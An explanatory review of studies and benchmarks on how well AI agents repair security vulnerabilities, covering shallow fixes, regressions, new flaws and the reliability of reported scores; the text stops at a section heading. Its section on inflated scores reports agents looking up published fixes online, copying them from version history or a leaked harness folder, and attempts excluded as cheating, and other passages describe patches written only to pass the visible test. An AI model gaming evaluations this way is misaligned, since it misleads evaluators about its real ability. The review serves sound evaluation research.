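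Patches classed as "failing on function" often failed very few tests. Across all 319 patches, the median functionality score was 0.999, where 1 means passing as many tests as the human fix. The typical bad patch in this experiment therefore left the program almost unchanged and still open to attack. By contrast, the leading agents' bad patches on PatchBench usually stopped the original attack.

The fix rate ranged from 45% for infinite loops to 0% for input validation, even though 95% of the input validation patches compiled. Al-Maamari suggests that a model can infer from the code how a loop should end, but that valid input depends on the purpose of each application. Permission flaws most often led to patches that worked normally but remained insecure (35%). The model's average score also tended to be lower for vulnerabilities that had needed larger human fixes (rank correlation −0.33).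 The length and complexity of the vulnerable code made no significant difference.

A repair can also remove the insecure code and put no defence in its place. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, gave 21 short insecure programs to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and scored 131 repairs, counting each as a success only if the insecure pattern was gone and the expected secure pattern was present. Of these repairs, 77% succeeded, but 16% removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one. In one example, the repair deletes a call to MD5, an outdated way to scramble passwords, and then stores the password in plain text. The result is less secure than the original, but a scanner that searches for MD5 would report the code as clean.

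The table gives the success rate and number of attempts for each type of flaw. Rashidi had several programs for some types, and the table lists each program's rate separately.

| Type of flaw | Al-Maamari | Rashidi |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop | 45% of 40 | Not tested |
| XML input that can pull in outside files | 40% of 25 | Not tested |
| File path that leads outside the permitted folder | 20% of 25 | 29% of 7; 67% of 6 |
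| Script injected into a web page | 17% of 30 | 71% of 7 |
| Permissions | 15% of 20 | Not tested |
| Input validation | 0% of 40 | Not tested |
| Redirect to any address the user supplies | Not tested | 0% of 3 |
| Weak password hash | Not tested | 43%, 57% and 86% of 7 each |
| Database query built from user input | Not tested | 86% of 7; 100% of 21 |

Rashidi concludes that models do well when they can swap an unsafe call for a standard safe one, and badly when they have to add a check the original code lacked. The results for database queries and redirects fit this account, but others don't. Replacing a weak password hash is a swap, but models succeeded only about half the time in two of the three programs. Checking an address before the program fetches it is an addition, yet models succeeded in four of five attempts.

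The samples are too small to settle the question. Forty patches in Al-Maamari's data come from five attempts at each of only eight vulnerabilities. Rashidi's scoring also relied on text patterns, so it could reject a sound repair written in an unexpected form or accept a defence that the model used wrongly.

### Does the crash report mislead the agent?

Researchers offer three main explanations for shallow fixes: the crash report directs the agent to the symptom, the agent stops as soon as its test passes, or the model misunderstands the flaw. More than one can apply to the same patch, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

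Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, built an agent called Kumushi that uses more evidence than the crash report. It spends up to 12 hours altering the PoC to produce other inputs that crash the program. These inputs tend to reach the same bug by different paths, so the functions they have in common are good candidates for the bug's location. Kumushi records which functions run on the way to each crash, adds others that the code links to the crash site, and gives the model a ranked list of 20 functions.

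Kumushi and Codex did about equally well on 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities when the researchers ran the PoC, the project's tests and further crashing inputs. Security experts then compared the patches without knowing which system had written each one. For the 144 bugs where both systems had a plausible patch, the experts preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and judged 37 equal. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065). This supports the idea that better evidence about a bug's origin leads to deeper fixes, but the two agents differ in more than their starting evidence.

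A preliminary study by Wang, Basque and colleagues suggests that finding the right place in the code is only part of the problem. They studied 24 bugs that an earlier agent, PatchAgent, had failed to fix in ten runs each. In nine cases it never found or examined the right place. In another nine it viewed the correct line but edited somewhere else, apparently because of the other code it had collected. In the last six it kept to the correct line but could not write a patch that compiled and stopped the crash.

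Nor can a crash report explain the Spring AI patches, because that flaw lets an attacker run code and need not crash anything.

### Does the agent stop when the test passes?

The PatchBench instructions called for a repair of the root cause, but they also required a valid fix to eliminate any sanitizer error or crash when the PoC runs. A guard at the crash site meets that second condition without repairing the root cause, so an agent that relies on the PoC has no reason to keep looking for the underlying flaw.

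The 1Password researchers describe patches that fit this explanation. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* quotes them as writing that models "added fragile guard code that satisfied tests" without addressing the root cause.

This is still conjecture. Shen and colleagues gave all their agents the same instructions and the same PoC test, so their results cannot show whether a stronger test while the agents worked would have led to deeper repairs. A weak test also can't explain every partial fix, because the models in Al-Maamari's and Rashidi's experiments had no test to run and still left flaws open or removed insecure code without replacing it.

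### Does the model misread the cause?

Experiments give more support to the idea that models often misunderstand the flaw. In *Not Just Any Example*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to repair 291 C and C++ vulnerabilities and to write a plan before any code. The models saw the vulnerable functions but no description of the flaw. Their plans identified the unsafe operation and the missing protection in 33.2% of attempts, and included every necessary step in 22.5%.

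The researchers then added three past fixes for other vulnerabilities to the prompt. When the fixes were relevant, the models identified the problem in 47.0% of attempts and wrote a complete plan in 31.8%. The share of vulnerabilities they repaired in at least one of three tries rose from 37.9% to 49.2%. Randomly chosen fixes barely changed any of these figures, so the gain came from the content of the examples, not the longer prompt.

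In one case, a Linux function fills in two fields of an object and then copies the whole object to a user's program. The copy includes a 16-byte name field that the function never set, which can expose leftover data from the kernel's memory. Given random examples, GLM-4.5-Air added a check on the destination pointer, which does not stop the leak. When the examples were relevant, it cleared the whole object before filling in the fields, as the developers had done.

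The size of the improvement depends partly on information that a developer fixing a new flaw would not have. Liu and colleagues chose the relevant examples by comparing them with the developers' own fix. When they compared the examples with the model's first attempt at a repair instead, part of the gain remained. GPT-6 Luna, one of the four models in the test, judged whether each patch worked. The researchers reviewed 60 patches it had accepted and agreed that 55 blocked the dangerous path.

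*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) offers weaker evidence from 14 older models. It tested them on 15 real Java vulnerabilities and 41 artificial variants that failed the same security tests in the same way. The models repaired the real ones more often, as one would expect if they partly remembered published fixes instead of working out the cause. But ten of the variants came from a single vulnerability, so the two groups are not closely matched. Al-Maamari also blames misunderstanding, but infers it from the failed patches, which can show that a repair was wrong but not why the model chose it.

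1Password varied what it told the models about the cause of a vulnerability and how to repair it. When that information was wrong, 15% of patches closed the vulnerability without side effects, compared with 31% when it was carefully checked and correct. The imperfect grading makes these figures uncertain too, but the direction of the difference agrees with what Liu and colleagues found.

When the models had correct information, more than two-thirds of their patches still fell short of a clean fix. All six vulnerabilities needed changes in several files, functions or code paths, and the researchers report in CyberScoop that the models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths. A model with correct information about the cause of a flaw can still miss some of the places that need repair.

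## What do the patches break?

A patch that closes every route to a flaw may still stop the program from doing something its users rely on, or it may add a new flaw.

### A valid call to PHP's `range()`

Le and colleagues explain their method using the bug in PHP's `range()` function, which incorrectly checked whether both of its endpoints were strings. PHP has an internal number for each type of value, and the code added the endpoints' type numbers and checked whether the sum reached twice the number for a string. But a lower type number and a higher one can reach the same sum. PHP then treated a plain number as a string and crashed when it tried to read the text.

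The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check for endpoints that are not strings, so mixed pairs now go to the code that handles numbers. A more defensive patch keeps the sum and raises an error just before the unsafe step unless both endpoints are strings.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests, but the defensive one rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which should return a list of numbers. Only the maintainers' new test catches this. According to a design document on PHP's wiki, `range()` reads both endpoints as numbers if one is a digit in quotes.

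Le and colleagues give `range(9.9, [])` as the call that crashed, but the PHP bug report they cite is titled "range(9.9, '0') causes segmentation fault". If the title is right, PHP was crashing on the call that should have worked, and the defensive patch only turns the crash into an error message. The patch would still pass a PoC test, because the researchers wrote their PoC scripts to report a failure only when the program crashes, not when it exits with an error. This is usually sensible, since a correct fix often has to reject a malicious input, but it also lets through a patch that rejects a valid one.

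### Three Claude models and the maintainers' tests

To find out how often this happens, Le and colleagues collected 112 old bugs (25 in C and C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 projects. They kept only bugs whose official fix came with a new or substantially changed test. They gave OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, a description of each bug and the commands for building and testing the project, but not the PoC. When the agent finished, they ran the PoC ten times, then the old tests, then the maintainers' new test. They repeated this with three Claude models and changed nothing else.

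| Model | PoC stopped | Old tests passed | Maintainers' test passed | PoC stopped, maintainers' test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 patches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 patches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 patches |

With Opus 4.7, the agent's patches stopped the PoC for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those patches (32.7%) failed the maintainers' test. For every model, about 95% of patches passed the old tests, including many that had not fixed the bug.

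In Le and colleagues' results, the pass rate rose by 16.9 percentage points on the maintainers' tests between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, and by 12.5 on the PoCs. These figures are more favourable to the newer models than the paper's own description, which calls the improvement on the maintainers' tests marginal and slower than the improvement on the PoCs. Most of the gain on the maintainers' tests came with Opus 4.7. But each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a few patches could be chance. Even the best model produced 33 patches that a PoC test would wrongly count as finished.

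The researchers also tested Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs with the PoC provided as a short, readable program. The number of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the maintainers' test rose only from 26 to 30. This is some evidence that agents write patches to pass the test they can see, though it too comes from one run.

### When a good patch fails the maintainers' test

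A patch that fails the maintainers' test is not always worse. Le and colleagues say such a test may check whether the patch addresses the root cause, preserves the intended functions, and follows the project's specifications and conventions. If a patch fails on the root cause, the program may still be vulnerable. If it fails on the intended functions, users lose functionality, as in the PHP case. But if it fails on conventions, it may only report an error differently than the maintainers chose to.

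The researchers accept that some of the tests may be too narrow, and recommend treating the pass rate as a lower bound on the patches' real quality. The 32.7% includes regressions, incomplete fixes and possibly some acceptable patches, so it is not a regression rate.

Still, regressions are probably a large part of it, since even the best agent on PatchBench preserved the program's behaviour in only 70.9% of tasks.

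Al-Maamari's results seem to point the other way. Of the 80 patches that stopped the exploit, only one failed the functional tests. Patches averaged 0.832 out of 1 for functionality but 0.251 for security, and the two scores were weakly positively correlated (r = 0.267). So patches that closed a flaw were no more likely than others to break something the tests covered. But passing functional tests is weak evidence that nothing else broke. In the Claude experiment, nearly all the patches also passed the old tests, but 33% to 44% of those that stopped the PoC, depending on the model, failed the maintainers' test.

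### Closing the exploit at the cost of the feature

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* counts patches that leave the program exploitable separately from patches that damage it. The study covers 41 flaws in applications where an attack passes through a language model. The researchers combined five agents (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Aider, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). AutoCodeRover and Agentless work only on Python, so those two attempted only 35 of the flaws.

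Each patch had to block several variants of the attack and pass tests of the application's normal functions. The researchers kept a functional test only if both the vulnerable program and the officially repaired one passed it. A patch therefore fails these tests only if it changes behavior that the maintainers' fix preserved, which makes them fairer than tests written for a particular fix.

According to the paper's summary, 72.3% of patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. The paper's detailed counts show that this is a share of the failed patches, not of all patches. The agents failed in 571 of 772 attempts and produced a patch in 469 of those failures. Of these 469 patches, 219 kept the normal functions but left the program exploitable, and 120 blocked the attacks but broke normal functions, for a total of 339, or 72.3%. If the 201 successful patches are included,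 about half of all patches passed only one set of tests, and 18% blocked the attacks but broke normal functions.

One of the 120 involves LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data. A model writes a database query, and SQLite runs it. An attacker could get the model to write an `ATTACH DATABASE` command, which can create files anywhere on the system. The agent's patch rejected any query that contained a word from a list of dangerous ones. This also blocked harmless queries, such as one that reads from a column named "attach". The developers instead used SQLite's permission system to forbid the action itself, so harmless queries that contain the word still run.

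The counts combine results from models of very different ability. OpenHands repaired 22 of the 41 flaws with GPT-5.2-Codex and only 3 with GPT-4o. A current model would probably produce fewer failures of both kinds, but the pooled counts cannot show whether the proportion of each kind would change.

### New vulnerabilities in ordinary bug fixes

A patch can also make a program less secure than it was. The largest study of this, *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025), looked at ordinary bug reports and feature requests, where the person or model writing the patch may not be thinking about security. It used SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from Python projects and the developers' own fixes. The study gave Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, the description of each issue and the files that the developers had changed, and asked it to rewrite those files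 in full.

The researchers ran three security scanners on the files before and after each patch and counted only new problems. Because scanners raise many false alarms, they kept a file only if at least two scanners reported something new in it. One researcher then read the remaining reports. For Llama's patches, the filter cut 1,440 reports to 185, and the researcher confirmed 135 vulnerabilities. For the developers' patches, the filter cut 1,398 reports to 17, and the researcher confirmed 12.

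They tested a newer small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and four agents on a smaller part of the collection.

| Author of the patches | Issues in the set | New vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
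| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

Llama introduced about eleven times as many vulnerabilities as the developers. The first version of the study, *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (June 2025), had put the ratio at nearly nine. But Llama introduced vulnerabilities in only 131 of 21,294 issues, or 0.6%. In the smaller set, three of the four agents and GPT-5.4 nano came close to the developers' count, though the counts are so low that a few more or fewer cases would change the comparison.

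OpenHands is the exception, but 35 of its 44 vulnerabilities came from just three issues. For one of those issues, its patch was more than 500,000 lines long. Across the models and agents, patches that added a vulnerability tended to change more files than patches that didn't.

In one case, OpenHands's patch for a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, introduced a SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker change what a database query does. Django checks some form entries with a database query, and a sorting instruction had ended up in a part of the query where it is not allowed. The developers removed the sorting instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder, which exists partly to prevent SQL injection, and assembled the query as text. It handled the values safely but pasted the field names directly into the text, so anyone able to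 control a field name could alter the query.

Llama made a similar mistake when asked in an issue to strengthen password protection. The project already used Argon2, an algorithm that is deliberately slow so that attackers cannot quickly try millions of guesses. Llama wrote a replacement based on SHA-256, which is much faster, instead of upgrading Argon2. It also wrote a password check that relied on the outdated MD5.

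Sajadi and colleagues assessed the patches before any review and included those that did not fix the issue. The four agents resolved only 22% to 34% of the issues, so a project's tests might have stopped some of the insecure patches for reasons other than security. The researchers also assumed that an attacker could reach any function that contained a suspect line, which may inflate the counts. But the two-scanner rule excluded some real problems. When the researchers checked 60 of the reports they had discarded, six were genuine, four of them in developers' patches. The gap between Llama and the developers may therefore be smaller than eleven to one.

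### Insecure code that passes its tests

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks, looking for code that passes its functional checks but is insecure. In 85 tasks the agent had to write a secure version of an insecure example, and in the other 65 it had to repair a real vulnerability. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

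Of 1,030 usable runs, 252 passed the functional checks but triggered a security scanner or a scoring rule for risky code. The researchers read these and confirmed 170 as insecure. Of those, the agent left out a necessary defence in 82, added one that an attacker could get around in 36, and introduced a new vulnerability in the other 52.

Most of these new vulnerabilities (32 of 52) were in configuration, such as settings files that the agent had created alongside the code, rather than in the repair itself. Ten were passwords or secret keys written directly into the program. The researchers rated 46 as medium severity and none as critical. Systems that divide the work among several roles, such as planner, engineer and reviewer, produced 41 of the 52, partly because two of these systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, generate many additional files.

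The 52 cases amount to 5% of the runs, but that figure is a poor estimate of how often agents add vulnerabilities. The researchers chose some tasks because they expected them to reveal rarer types of failure, and more than half the tasks were not repairs of existing software.

Bai and colleagues also report that the reviewer role rarely flagged the problem in the 170 confirmed cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a case counted only if the final output was still insecure, which excluded any flaw that a reviewer noticed and the engineer removed. The similarity between the systems' mistakes is more informative. On 26 tasks, which account for 107 of the cases, at least three of the seven systems produced the same type of vulnerability. Either a shared model or the tasks themselves could explain this, and the experiment did not include a second model that would help separate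 the two explanations.

There is less evidence on current models. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet behind 1Password's results, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes subtly changed an application's behaviour while fixing a flaw. Wheeler cites its finding that 53.9% of patches left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both. That total does not show how many patches added a new vulnerability, and critics dispute the study's setup. On PatchBench, which also tested recent models, only about 4% of patches caused new memory errors on harmless inputs, but that check cannot detect flaws such as SQL injection.

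*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that some repairs of insecure AI-written code introduced new weaknesses, often through the code added to check or clean the user's input.

### Tests that preserve the mistake

Having the agent write the missing tests may not solve this, because a model that writes tests for existing code may take whatever the code does as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measured this by inserting 60,780 faults into 145 proposed code changes and having language models write tests for the results. For between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, the models wrote tests that passed on the faulty code and would fail if somebody corrected it. They wrote tests that revealed a fault less often.

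If a model wrote tests for the defensive PHP patch in this way, one might require `range(9.9, '0')` to raise an error. That test would then fail when a maintainer made the call work again.

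## How far can the reported success rates be believed?

A benchmark score depends on a model's ability, but also on whether the model has seen the answer before, whether it can look the answer up during the test, and whether the testing software works properly. These other factors can push the score above or below the model's real ability. They affect most tests of AI-written patches, including 1Password's August 2026 study, which critics say made the models look worse than they are.

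### Patches that match the historical fix

Most patching benchmarks use old vulnerabilities in open-source software, with fixes that have been public for months or years. Models learn from public code, so an agent may repeat a fix it has seen instead of working one out. In the podcast interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) recalls that a Qwen model, when given an entry from a contest for deliberately confusing C programs, named the contest and the year.

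Shen and colleagues measured how closely agents' patches resemble the developers' own. Their score, DiffBLEU, adds up four comparisons, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

similarity = 0.3T + 0.3K + 0.2C + 0.2D

T is the overlap in short runs of code symbols between the two patches. K is the same overlap with extra weight on programming keywords such as `if`. Both treat added and removed lines separately and ignore comments and message wording. C compares the branches and loops in the code around each patch, and D compares how values pass from one variable to another in that code. Two patches with identical text but nothing in common in the surrounding code would score 0.6. The researchers count anything above 0.75 as a close match.

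To choose that threshold, three security researchers compared 100 AI-written patches with the developers' patches and voted on whether each pair was substantially similar. They then checked the threshold on another 100 pairs. They judged every pair above it to be similar, but only 1.1% of those below it.

The table gives the percentage of patches that closely matched the developers' fix. A model working alone had only the vulnerable code and could not run anything.

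| Model | Alone, SEC-bench | With an agent, SEC-bench | With an agent, PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 8.3 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 10.7 | 27.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (OpenHands) | 13.0 | 24.3 | 0.9 |

On average, about 25% of the agents' patches on SEC-bench closely matched the historical fix. In a task from OpenEXR, a library for image files, Codex added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. It worded the error messages differently, added a comment and changed the limit of a loop.

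A close match does not prove that an agent remembered the fix, because a missing boundary check often has one obvious repair that two programmers could write independently. Shen and colleagues cannot inspect the companies' training data and do not claim to have identified memorised text. If the SEC-bench matches came from memory, one would expect the near-zero figures on PatchBench, where the researchers had altered the code. But agents also often edited the wrong place on PatchBench, which would lower the similarity even if memory played no part.

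It is also unclear why agents match the old fix more than twice as often as the models alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole project helps a model recall more. But Le and colleagues report that SEC-bench leaves each project's full version history in the agent's workspace, so an agent could also produce a close match by reading the later fix there instead of recalling it.

Either way, the effect on the simplest measure of success seems small, because Codex blocked PoCs about as often in PatchBench's altered code as in the original. Le and colleagues also argue that memory cannot explain most of the success in their own tests. An agent that mainly reproduced the maintainers' fixes should also pass the maintainers' tests, and the agents they tested often did not. Memory could matter more under strict checks, which an exact copy of a good fix would pass but a shallow guard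 would not.

### Looking up the answer

Some agents found the published fix online during the evaluation. Le and colleagues ran Claude Code with its standard web tools on a flaw in xz, a Go package for compressed files. Right after reading the bug report, the agent made four web requests, the last of which fetched the maintainers' patch. Eleven steps later it finished a fix that passed both the proof of concept (PoC) and the maintainers' test, and in its closing message it named the published fix it had followed.

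In another trial, the researchers left the project's version history in place. The flaw was in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from HTML, and the bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent searched the history for that issue, found a commit with the change it needed, and copied it almost line for line. Le and colleagues point out that a human programmer would sensibly do the same. But a newly discovered vulnerability has no existing fix to find, so a score earned this way does not show how well the agent would fix new flaws.

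The third leak was a mistake in the researchers' own harness, the software that runs an agent and scores its patch. An early version gave the agent access to a folder that also held the official fix. When the agent worked on a crash in PHP's debugger, its first six actions all involved that folder, and its code changes were identical to the maintainers'.

Other testers have also found models reusing existing fixes. Evaluators at NIST found that OpenAI's o3 model downloaded the newest version of a library, or installed it with a package manager, and read the fix there. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), from the security company Endor Labs, reports strong first results for several new models, especially Claude Opus 4.8, but a closer review showed that answers left in the workspace and patches the models recalled had inflated some of the scores. To keep agents from looking up answers,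 *CVE-Bench*, a smaller test of security patches, gives them no general command line. They can read, search and edit files and run the project's tests, but they cannot search its history or the web.

Such precautions are uncommon. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, six keep the full version history, and none blocks internet access at the network level. Switching off an agent's web search is not enough if the agent can still download files from the command line.

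These examples show how a score can rise without the model improving, but they give little idea of how much. Le and colleagues found the exposed-folder problem in about 5% of the cases in one full run, but gave no rate for web searches or version histories. PatchBench turned off web search and browsing, so its 59% is less open to this objection than the SEC-bench scores.

### Faults that lower the score

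An agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its patches. Le and colleagues ran OpenCode with Claude Sonnet 4.0 twice on their 112 bugs. In one run the prompt included the commands for building and testing each project, and in the other the agent had to work them out. In C and C++, 92% of patches stopped the PoC with the commands and 72% without. The figures were 84% and 80% for Rust, and 69.4% and 72.6% for Go.

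The difference between languages arises because Go and Rust projects nearly all build with the same few commands, while each C or C++ project may have its own procedure, and an agent that cannot build the program cannot test its patch. But 20 percentage points is only five bugs out of 25, from a single run. The commands also helped much less on the stricter measure. The agent passed the maintainers' test on nine of the 25 bugs with the commands and seven without.

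Le and colleagues also found that the harness had marked a correct patch as wrong. In Fiber, a web framework written in Go, Claude Code fixed the root cause and extended an existing test to cover the fix. The maintainers had changed the same test in their own fix, and the harness could not insert their version over Claude Code's edits. Such conflicts occurred in as many as 32% of the cases in one full run, though some of those patches may have been wrong anyway. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

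A subtler problem was a delay inside Claude Code. Before running each command, the program used a second, smaller Claude model to check whether the command was safe. The researchers' set-up had no connection to that model, so each check stalled for about two minutes before Claude Code ran the command anyway. The delays added up to tens of minutes on some tasks, and were longest in large projects, where an agent has to run many commands. On a benchmark with a time limit, the resulting timeouts would count as failures of the model. The agent's own record of its work did not show the cause, and the researchers found it only by checking a separate log of requests.

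Tests can also be too narrow. In May 2026 *CVE-Bench* found that five of its security tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points and did not change the ranking.

Small distortions like these can reorder a leaderboard, where a few points often separate the top systems. Le and colleagues worry more about their effect on training. Developers increasingly train new models on benchmark runs that passed, so the models learn to imitate copied or shallow patches that pass and to avoid good patches that fail.

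Even an accurate score may not predict whether maintainers would want the patch. For ordinary software changes, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. This suggests that passing the tests overstates how useful an agent's first attempt is. METR adds that the agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, could not respond to a reviewer's comments as a human programmer would. With feedback, they might have done better.

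### 1Password's six vulnerabilities

1Password's study avoids some of these problems but has others. Mierczuk and colleagues, at the company's new research group Off-by-1 Labs, began it on 20 May 2026. Hoodlet, one of the three authors, told Bressers that earlier studies often used flaws that were six to eighteen months old, so the solutions had probably entered the models' training data. The researchers therefore chose flaws that had been public for less than two months. They also wanted serious ones, which a company might hurry to fix with AI.

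The last column of the table gives each flaw's severity on CVSS, a standard scale that runs to 10.

| Software | What an attacker could do | Made public in 2026 | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, a Java library | Run code remotely without logging in | 26 March | 9.8 |
| ActiveMQ, a messaging server | Run code remotely after logging in | 7 April | 8.8 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Run code by planting instructions for the model | 23 April | 10.0 |
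| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain greater privileges on the same machine | 29 April | 7.8 |
| Chrome | Escape the browser's protective sandbox | 12 May | 8.3 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code remotely without logging in | 12 May | 9.8 |

The researchers gave these flaws to GPT-5.5, working in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code. In three separate modes, each model wrote a patch in one go, revised its patch with the help of a validator, or explored the problem freely. Each flaw had nine prompts, which differed in writing style, instructions, and how complete and accurate their information was. With 20 attempts at every combination of mode and prompt, each model made 540 attempts per flaw, and the two made 6,480 in total.

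The maintainers had already published their fixes, so an agent could have looked them up. An automatic check searched the record of each attempt for signs of this, and the researchers excluded the 400 attempts it flagged. Including them would probably have raised the success rate, since Mierczuk and colleagues report that cheating tends to inflate success rates.

Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% closed the vulnerability without breaking anything else. Another 20.1% closed it but wrongly changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. Most of these failures were incomplete fixes. Yamashita (山下, 2026) reports in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, a Japanese news article on the study, that 51.5% of all patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new one, with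 some overlap.

Headlines about the same data disagree because they treat the 20.1% differently. The Japanese headline, which calls three in four patches defective, counts the 20.1% as failures. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* does not.

The thousands of attempts covered only six vulnerabilities. Repeating each task hundreds of times gives a precise average for those six but little information about others. 1Password reports that the rate of clean fixes varied considerably between flaws, so a different six could have produced a very different average. The researchers also deliberately chose flaws with complicated repairs, so the 26% figure is not an estimate for vulnerabilities in general.

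### The effect of right and wrong guidance

A bug report can be wrong about the cause of a flaw or the best way to fix it, so the researchers put misleading information in some of the agents' prompts. The table gives the share of clean fixes.

| Information in the prompt | Clean fixes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully checked and correct | 31% | 1Password |
| All prompts together | 26.0% | 1Password |
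| No advice on how to fix the flaw | 24.7% | Yamashita |
| Wrong cause or wrong direction for the fix | 15% | 1Password |
| A plausible but wrong fix | 7.4% | Yamashita |

These groups may overlap. The lowest figure comes from prompts that proposed a specific wrong repair. Yamashita reports that agents sometimes made that repair even after finding evidence against it.

In a commentary on flyingpenguin, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer reports that the "fix rate" in the August version of the study fell from 65.0% with correct guidance to 15.2% with wrong guidance. 1Password's revised account gives 31% and 15% and does not mention the 65.0%.

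The two pairs may measure different things. The August figures may include every patch that closed the flaw, even if it changed the program's behaviour, which would explain why the rate for correct guidance was higher than 31%. But the rate for wrong guidance is practically the same in both versions, so this explanation works only if almost none of the patches that closed the flaw under wrong guidance changed the program's behaviour. Alternatively, the 65.0% may come from a smaller group of prompts or attempts. A general regrading is unlikely, because the overall results of 26.0% and 53.9% are the same in August and October. The published figures do not show which explanation is right, so it would be wrong to read them as a fall from 65% to 31%.

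The answer affects how much weight the critics' main complaint deserves. If correct guidance produced clean fixes in only 31% of attempts, the misleading prompts lowered the overall rate by about five points, and the models did badly even with that help. If the true figure is closer to 65%, the choice of prompts explains much of the poor result.

### The critics' case

Trail of Bits, a security company, published *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* on 15 September 2026. Wheeler summarises its main objections: in some prompts the researchers told the agents to apply the wrong fix, in some they prohibited testing, and they used only the default settings for how much a model reasons before answering.

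Testing wrong advice is realistic, but an average over good and bad advice depends on how many bad prompts the researchers wrote. The ban on testing probably lowered the results as well. In Le and colleagues' experiment, agents with information on how to build and test a C or C++ program stopped more PoCs, but passed only a few more of the maintainers' tests. The revised post does not break down results by mode or instruction, so the size of the effect on clean fixes is unclear.

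The study ran GPT-5.5 at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort, which were the default settings. Many developers never change these, so the results may describe ordinary use better than they describe the models' limits. PatchBench may also fail to show those limits, because Shen and colleagues set every model to medium effort.

Ottenheimer objects to the grading. The two models under test graded each other's patches and their own, and their verdicts often disagreed with the researchers' review. He also reports that the answer key was wrong for Copy Fail, the Linux flaw. The graders treated the kernel maintainers' first fix as correct, but it contained an off-by-one error (a count that is wrong by one), which the maintainers repaired in their next change. The same error appeared in 248 patches, 129 of 400 by GPT-5.5 and 119 of 383 by Claude, and the graders flagged it in 24 of them.

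If they had noticed all 248, the share of patches with a new flaw could have been about 8% instead of 4.5%. For the Chrome flaw, around 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the vulnerability to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these as clean. The researchers found both problems themselves and described them in the paper. Ottenheimer complains that they left the headline figures unchanged and did not mention the problems in the abstract or the blog post.

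These grading errors make the models look better than they were. The objections from Trail of Bits suggest that the test also understated what the models could do, since better prompts, testing and more reasoning would probably have produced better patches. Both criticisms can be right, so fewer than 26% of these patches may have been good, and the two models might have scored above 26% under better conditions.

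The researchers also did not give professional programmers the same six flaws with the same information, so the study cannot show whether people would do better than 26%. Ottenheimer notes that the maintainers' own first fixes were faulty in two of the projects the paper discusses.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the paper's scholarship. In the August version, the researchers claimed that there was very little earlier work on the subject, but they did not cite Meta's AutoPatchBench, a direct predecessor, and most of their 19 sources were company blog posts. Hussain also found arithmetic errors and a diagram that lacks the markings mentioned in its caption, and she objects to the researchers calling comments from three industry colleagues "peer review". She asked 1Password to correct or retract the paper. Her points are a reason to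 read it more cautiously, but she did not test any patches and offers no alternative to the 26% figure.

### Why 86% is an upper limit

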